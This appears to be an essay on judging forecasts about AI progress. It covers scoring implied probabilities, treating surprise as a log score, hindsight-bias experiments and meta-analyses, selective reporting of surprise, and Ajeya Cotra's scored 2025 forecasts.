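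Redwood Research tried the method on Amodei's remark. It took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, and from that inferred a 65% chance within six months. The writer thought their own forecast, had they made one, would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit". A one-bit lead means having given twice the probability to what happened. Amodei's implied chance of a miss was 35%, so the writer must have had in mind about 75–80%. Neither of them had stated a probability in advance, so the writer supplied both numbers.

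The result depends heavily on the probability attributed to Amodei. The next table assumes that the prediction failed and that the writer would have given a 75% chance of failure.

| Probability assigned to Amodei | His Brier score | Writer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.6 bits |
| 65% | 0.42 | 1.1 bits |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.9 bits |

Graders can reduce this problem by asking several people who don't know the outcome what probability the text implies, then publishing the range of their answers. Stastny and Lehner suggest that if readers' numbers vary widely, the text didn't make a meaningful forecast. A grader who reports a score only when readers broadly agree will have fewer forecasts to score, but the scores will depend less on the grader.

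The State of AI Report's nine open predictions for 2027 would be simpler to grade, because its website already asks readers to vote on what will happen. If the site collected a probability from each reader now and published the average for each prediction, a grader could add up the averages to get the number of predictions readers expect to come true, then compare it with the number that do. The result would show whether the authors pick events that happen more often than their readers expect. Judging the authors' own calibration would still require them to publish their probabilities.

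## Why reported surprise is weak evidence about calibration

People who recorded no forecast often report how surprised they were instead. "I didn't expect this so soon" sounds like an admission of a bad forecast, and "this was obvious" sounds like proof of a good one. But "surprise" can mean two things. One is a feeling that a person reports. The other is a number that anyone can calculate from the probability the person recorded beforehand:

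surprise = −ln(probability given to what happened).

This is the log score for a single outcome. *Novelty or Surprise?* similarly separates the emotion of surprise from the mismatch between expectation and observation that causes it. The log score doesn't depend on how anyone felt about the outcome. AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, for example, had a surprise of 3.77 for the superforecasters, who had given it a 2.3% chance, and 2.45 for the domain experts, who had given it 8.6%.

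### How often a calibrated forecaster should be surprised

When a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the surprise is 0.22 if it happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. If the forecaster is calibrated, surprise averages 0.50 over many such events. The average rises to 0.71 if the events happen 65% of the time and falls to 0.29 if they happen 95% of the time. Average surprise can therefore be too low for a calibrated forecaster as well as too high.

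A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should also miss one time in five. The table shows how often forecasters with different true coverage would see a miss, assuming the questions are independent.

| True coverage of "80%" intervals | At least one miss in 10 | No miss in 10 | No miss in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too narrow) | 99% | 1% | Under 0.01% |
| 80% (calibrated) | 89% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% (too wide) | 40% | 60% | 36% |

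Someone who says "AI surprised me this year" has told us almost nothing about whether their ranges were too narrow, because a calibrated forecaster with ten ranges could say so in nine years out of ten. Never being surprised is more informative. Twenty ranges without a miss are about 31 times as likely from the forecaster whose ranges are too wide as from the calibrated one. (AI outcomes move together, so one uneventful year is weaker evidence than that.)

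People differ in how unlikely an event must be before they call it surprising. One person may call an event surprising if they had given it a 30% chance, and another only if they had given it 2%. Their reports therefore aren't comparable, even if both remember their forecasts perfectly.

### Hindsight bias

Most people don't remember their forecasts perfectly. Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember or judge an outcome as having been more predictable than it was, once people know it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that started this line of research, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

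In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read no ending. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of them received false information. All the students then gave probabilities for the four possible outcomes. In one version, students who read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the probability was 21.3% among students who read no ending and 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

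Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, based on four events, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, learning of an outcome raised the probability students gave it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students who believed the British had won put more weight on a sentence about British officers learning caution after defeats than students who believed the British had lost.

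People who know an outcome may be right to give it a higher probability, since it can teach them something about the forces behind it. In the second experiment, 80 students were therefore asked to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. They still gave it probabilities 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't known it. In the third, 94 students guessed how others without the information had answered, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Somebody who reads about an AI breakthrough and then says that forecasters should have seen it coming is, like these 94 students, judging what others would have predicted while knowing the outcome.

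### Remembering forecasts of Nixon's trips

The closest parallel to a forecaster looking back at past forecasts is an experiment on President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Two weeks to several months after the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had happened. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reports 119 participants.

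About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually gave to events they thought had happened. For events they thought hadn't happened, 57% remembered giving lower probabilities, which is not significantly different from half. The first effect seemed to grow with time. It appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

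Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical remembered probabilities. According to those lines, a student who had given an event 30% would remember about 65% if they thought it had happened and about 26% if they thought it hadn't. Using the formula for surprise, the event that happened should have carried a surprise of 1.20, but the remembered forecast implies only 0.43. (Some of the points behind the lines come from very few answers, so the exact figures are rough.)

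Many events were surprising given the students' actual forecasts. The students believed that 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given 5%. But among the events they remembered giving less than 30%, almost none had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gave an event 30%, was unprepared when it happened, and later remembers having given it 50%. That person resolves to prepare for 50% events in future, and is unprepared again when the next 30% event happens.

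Making a forecast doesn't seem to protect people from the bias. Another 64 participants made no forecasts before the trips and only estimated afterwards what they would have said. Their answers showed a bias in the same direction, and of about the same size, when compared with the first group's typical forecasts. Any protection must come from keeping a record of the forecast and looking it up.

### How large the bias is

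*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If judgements follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), also found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so laboratory results may exaggerate the bias for AI news.

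Recent replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper disagree. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, well above the meta-analytic average. The other two failed. Seda and colleagues (2025) ran one of these with 431 people in Brazil, reported in a paper also called *Hindsight Bias*. They found no significant difference in the planned comparisons and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled everything. The two failures may be closely related, since both looked for a link with symptoms of depression.

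These replications used written scenarios and didn't ask people to recall their own forecasts. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, tested both situations in one experiment and found hindsight bias in both. The bias is probably real, but its size varies too much to correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from what a forecaster remembers.

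Hindsight bias can also spread between questions. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people's memories of their estimates moved towards the truth even when they had learned only the true values of other objects in the same domain. Their estimates for new objects also improved, so the bias looks like a side effect of learning. If the same happens with AI forecasts, learning one benchmark score could distort a person's memory of what they predicted for the others.

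### "I said so", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews evidence that the bias has three forms. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("it had to happen"), and foreseeability is a belief about oneself ("I knew it would happen"). The forms partly depend on different things, although the paper describes the evidence for separating them as sparse. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* treats them as independent enough to occur alone or together.

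A written forecast corrects only the first of these. Suppose an analyst wrote down a 20% chance that AI revenue would pass $30 billion in 2025, and it did. She can't claim to have predicted it, but she may still believe that the growth was inevitable and that anyone who had looked carefully at the early sales figures would have known. Her notes don't test that belief, which will affect how harshly she grades other people.

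Graders also can't assume that specialists remember their expectations more accurately. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less hindsight bias among people familiar with the task, but Roese and Vohs report that Guilbault's later analysis, which included more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and the bias. Bernstein, Aßfalg and Kumar write in *Looking backward and forward on hindsight bias* that overconfidence increases the bias and well-calibrated confidence reduces it. Overconfident forecasters, whose calibration most needs checking, may therefore also have the least reliable memories of what they expected.

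### When an outcome is very surprising

Hindsight usually makes events look more predictable than they seemed beforehand, but strong surprise can shrink or reverse this bias. Graders therefore can't treat every report of surprise as an understatement. *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* (Ofir and Mazursky, 1997) reports three experiments in which people showed the usual bias when outcomes were mildly or moderately surprising. When outcomes were highly surprising, people judged them less predictable than they had seemed beforehand.

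Müller and Stahlberg (2007), in *The role of surprise in hindsight bias*, propose that people take strong surprise as a sign that the outcome was far from what they had believed, and use the feeling directly to estimate how far off they were. They also propose that surprise makes people search for an explanation and, while searching, recall more of the facts that made the outcome seem unlikely.

Roese and Vohs conclude that surprising outcomes can increase hindsight bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise. This may be why Fischhoff's students showed a larger effect for less likely outcomes. They read a short passage about a distant war, which gave them plenty of material for an explanation and little reason to feel shocked.

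People's stake in the outcome also affects how surprised they say they were. When something they controlled fails, such as a project at work, they tend to say they couldn't have seen it coming, which spares them blame. But they tend to say they knew a disappointment would happen if they only watched it. For instance, supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias about his defeat in Israel's 1999 election than his opponents did.

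People regularly describe AI news as either obvious or surprising. When a model suddenly does far better on a mathematics benchmark, a commentator who can point to a new training method may call the result obvious in retrospect, while a manager who had planned for slower progress has a reason to say that nobody saw it coming. The two might have given the result the same probability a year earlier. Professional pride can also lead people to understate their surprise. The Center for the Study of Intelligence says that intelligence analysts "rarely appear--or allow themselves to appear--very surprised" by events they are following.

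### Who reports surprise

The reports that reach the public are also a selected sample. Suppose forecasters have made 1,000 calibrated forecasts about the speed of AI progress, each with an 80% interval. Progress is faster than the interval in about 100 cases and slower in about 100. The shares of people who post about the result are invented.

| Outcome | Forecasts | Share who post | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
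| Faster than the range | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Inside the range | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Slower than the range | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Of the 76 posts, 60 report a surprise, though only a fifth of the forecasts missed. Surprises at fast and slow progress were equally common, but the posts report five times as many at fast progress. Forecasters were neither overconfident nor far too cautious about AI, but a reader relying on the posts would conclude they were both.

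Some imbalance of this kind is likely because people can react to an announcement of fast progress on the day it comes, whereas slow progress is a series of months without such an announcement. For example, METR's listing of an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes was news in May 2026, but the lack of a longer one over the following months did not become news on any particular day.

People may not mainly share what surprises them, however. *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* reports two experiments in which people preferred to share information that fitted their beliefs, although they rated it less surprising than information that didn't. This suggests that people who already expect rapid AI progress pass on evidence of it, while sceptics pass on evidence of failures. The public record is unrepresentative whether people share what surprises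 them or what fits their beliefs, but in the second case the direction of the error depends on whom one follows.

A statement of surprise can also express an opinion. Someone who says "I'm shocked by how good this is" may want governments to act or investors to buy, and someone who says "surprisingly little has changed" may think AI is overvalued. Some statements of surprise come with numbers that readers can check. When the AI Futures Project called progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow", it could point to its scenario's forecast, which was more than ten points above the best actual score. This example also shows that people who expect rapid progress sometimes publicise evidence against it.

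### Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Ajeya Cotra's review of her 2025 forecasts shows how a written record can add information to an impression of surprise. On 13 December 2024 she registered answers to the AI Digest survey's questions on benchmarks, OpenAI's risk ratings, revenue and public concern. When she scored them a year later on Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark, much too low on revenue, somewhat too high on public concern, and reasonably good on the risk ratings.

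This is the reverse of the usual claim that AI forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical usefulness. Cotra felt that she had made the usual mistake in earlier years, but she hadn't registered clear predictions then and so couldn't be sure. Her errors may really have changed direction in 2025, or she may have remembered the benchmark results that had impressed her and forgotten the ones that hadn't, and no one can now find out which. In the title of her February 2026 post, she said that she had underestimated AI capabilities "again", which fits her impression of the earlier years better than it fits her scores for 2025.

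FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which her forecast was too low. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 24% roughly a week after she answered. Without the date on her forecast, a grader might think she had seen that result and still expected little progress.

Cotra had trouble explaining her revenue forecast of about $17 billion, even though the number was on record. She first blamed her misreading of the question, then realised that she must have multiplied the organisers' starting figure, so the misreading hadn't caused the error. Her first explanation was coherent and partly true, and such explanations make past errors easy to misunderstand.

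Since that starting figure was probably too low, Cotra was also less pessimistic about the growth of AI companies than her answer made her look. This is one person's record for one year, so it can't overturn the usual view of forecasters, but it does show that an experienced forecaster's sense of her own bias may not match her next set of scores.

### What a record needs to replace memory

A useful record contains the date, the exact wording of the question, a probability or range, and the reasons. Cotra's case shows why the date and the reasons matter. The exact wording prevents a forecaster from later counting a different event as the one they had in mind. The probability matters because people can misremember it, as the students in the Nixon experiment did. The reasons can be as short as "starting revenue times four", which would have settled where Cotra's $17 billion came from.

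It also helps to write down, before the outcome, how the forecast could fail in each direction. Roese and Vohs similarly recommend that people who already know an outcome explain how things could have turned out differently. Physicians who gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias about the correct one, though the bias didn't disappear. Listing many alternatives can backfire, because struggling to think of a tenth makes all of them seem implausible, so two or three are enough. The studies in Guilbault and colleagues' analysis that tried to reduce the bias didn't find smaller effects, but looking up a written forecast doesn't depend on any such technique.

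### Surprise as a cheap signal

Reported surprise can still be useful where no forecasts exist. Nobody can write a forecasting question about every development in AI, and some of the most important may be ones no one thought to ask about. Asking people how surprised they were takes seconds. *Calculated Feelings* also notes that surprise follows probability in ordinary cases. For example, people are more surprised by rain when it was unlikely, and by winning a gamble when the odds were worse.

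In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) tested the link between recorded confidence and reported surprise. In their first study, 446 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs and said how likely each guess was to be within ten pounds. They were 66% confident on average and right 36% of the time. When a guess was wrong, each extra ten points of confidence went with about six more points of surprise on a 100-point scale, so someone who had been 90% sure reported about 18 points more surprise than someone who had been 60% sure. A grader who hasn't seen a forecast can therefore learn something about how confident it was from the surprise reported afterward.

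The second study used ranges, as many AI forecasts do, and found almost no link. Its 115 participants gave 50% intervals for people's weights and for the numbers on bingo balls. When the answer fell outside an interval, the interval's width hardly predicted how surprised they were. Moore and Schatz suggest that two effects may have cancelled out, since people with narrow intervals are surprised because they were more confident, and people with wide ones because even a wide range missed. Participants did widen their intervals after a miss, but how surprised they had felt made no further difference. A person who says they were surprised and have updated therefore gives only weak assurance that their next range will be better.

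These participants reported their surprise moments after learning the answer, with no audience and nothing at stake. Reports of surprise about AI often come months later and in public, so they are likely to be less informative.

The direction of surprise is probably more useful than its frequency. A forecaster whose medians are about right should be surprised by fast progress about as often as by slow progress. By chance, nine or more of ten independent surprises would be in the same direction only about 2% of the time, so a forecaster with that record is probably biased. But selective posting produces the same pattern, so a survey would have to ask everyone on a fixed date about a list of results chosen in advance, including dull ones. If the organisers also had recorded forecasts for some of the results, they could measure how well reported surprise matched the surprise calculated from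 those forecasts before relying on reported surprise for the rest.

For a single development, it may be better to question people who don't yet know the outcome. Many people won't have heard about a given benchmark score or company result when it comes out. A researcher can describe to some of them the situation before the result and ask for a probability, as Fischhoff did with his comparison groups. Fischhoff reports that in five other experiments, placing possible outcomes in the past rather than the future didn't change how likely people thought they were. Such answers can therefore substitute for forecasts that nobody made at the time, but only for people who don't follow AI closely enough to have heard the news.
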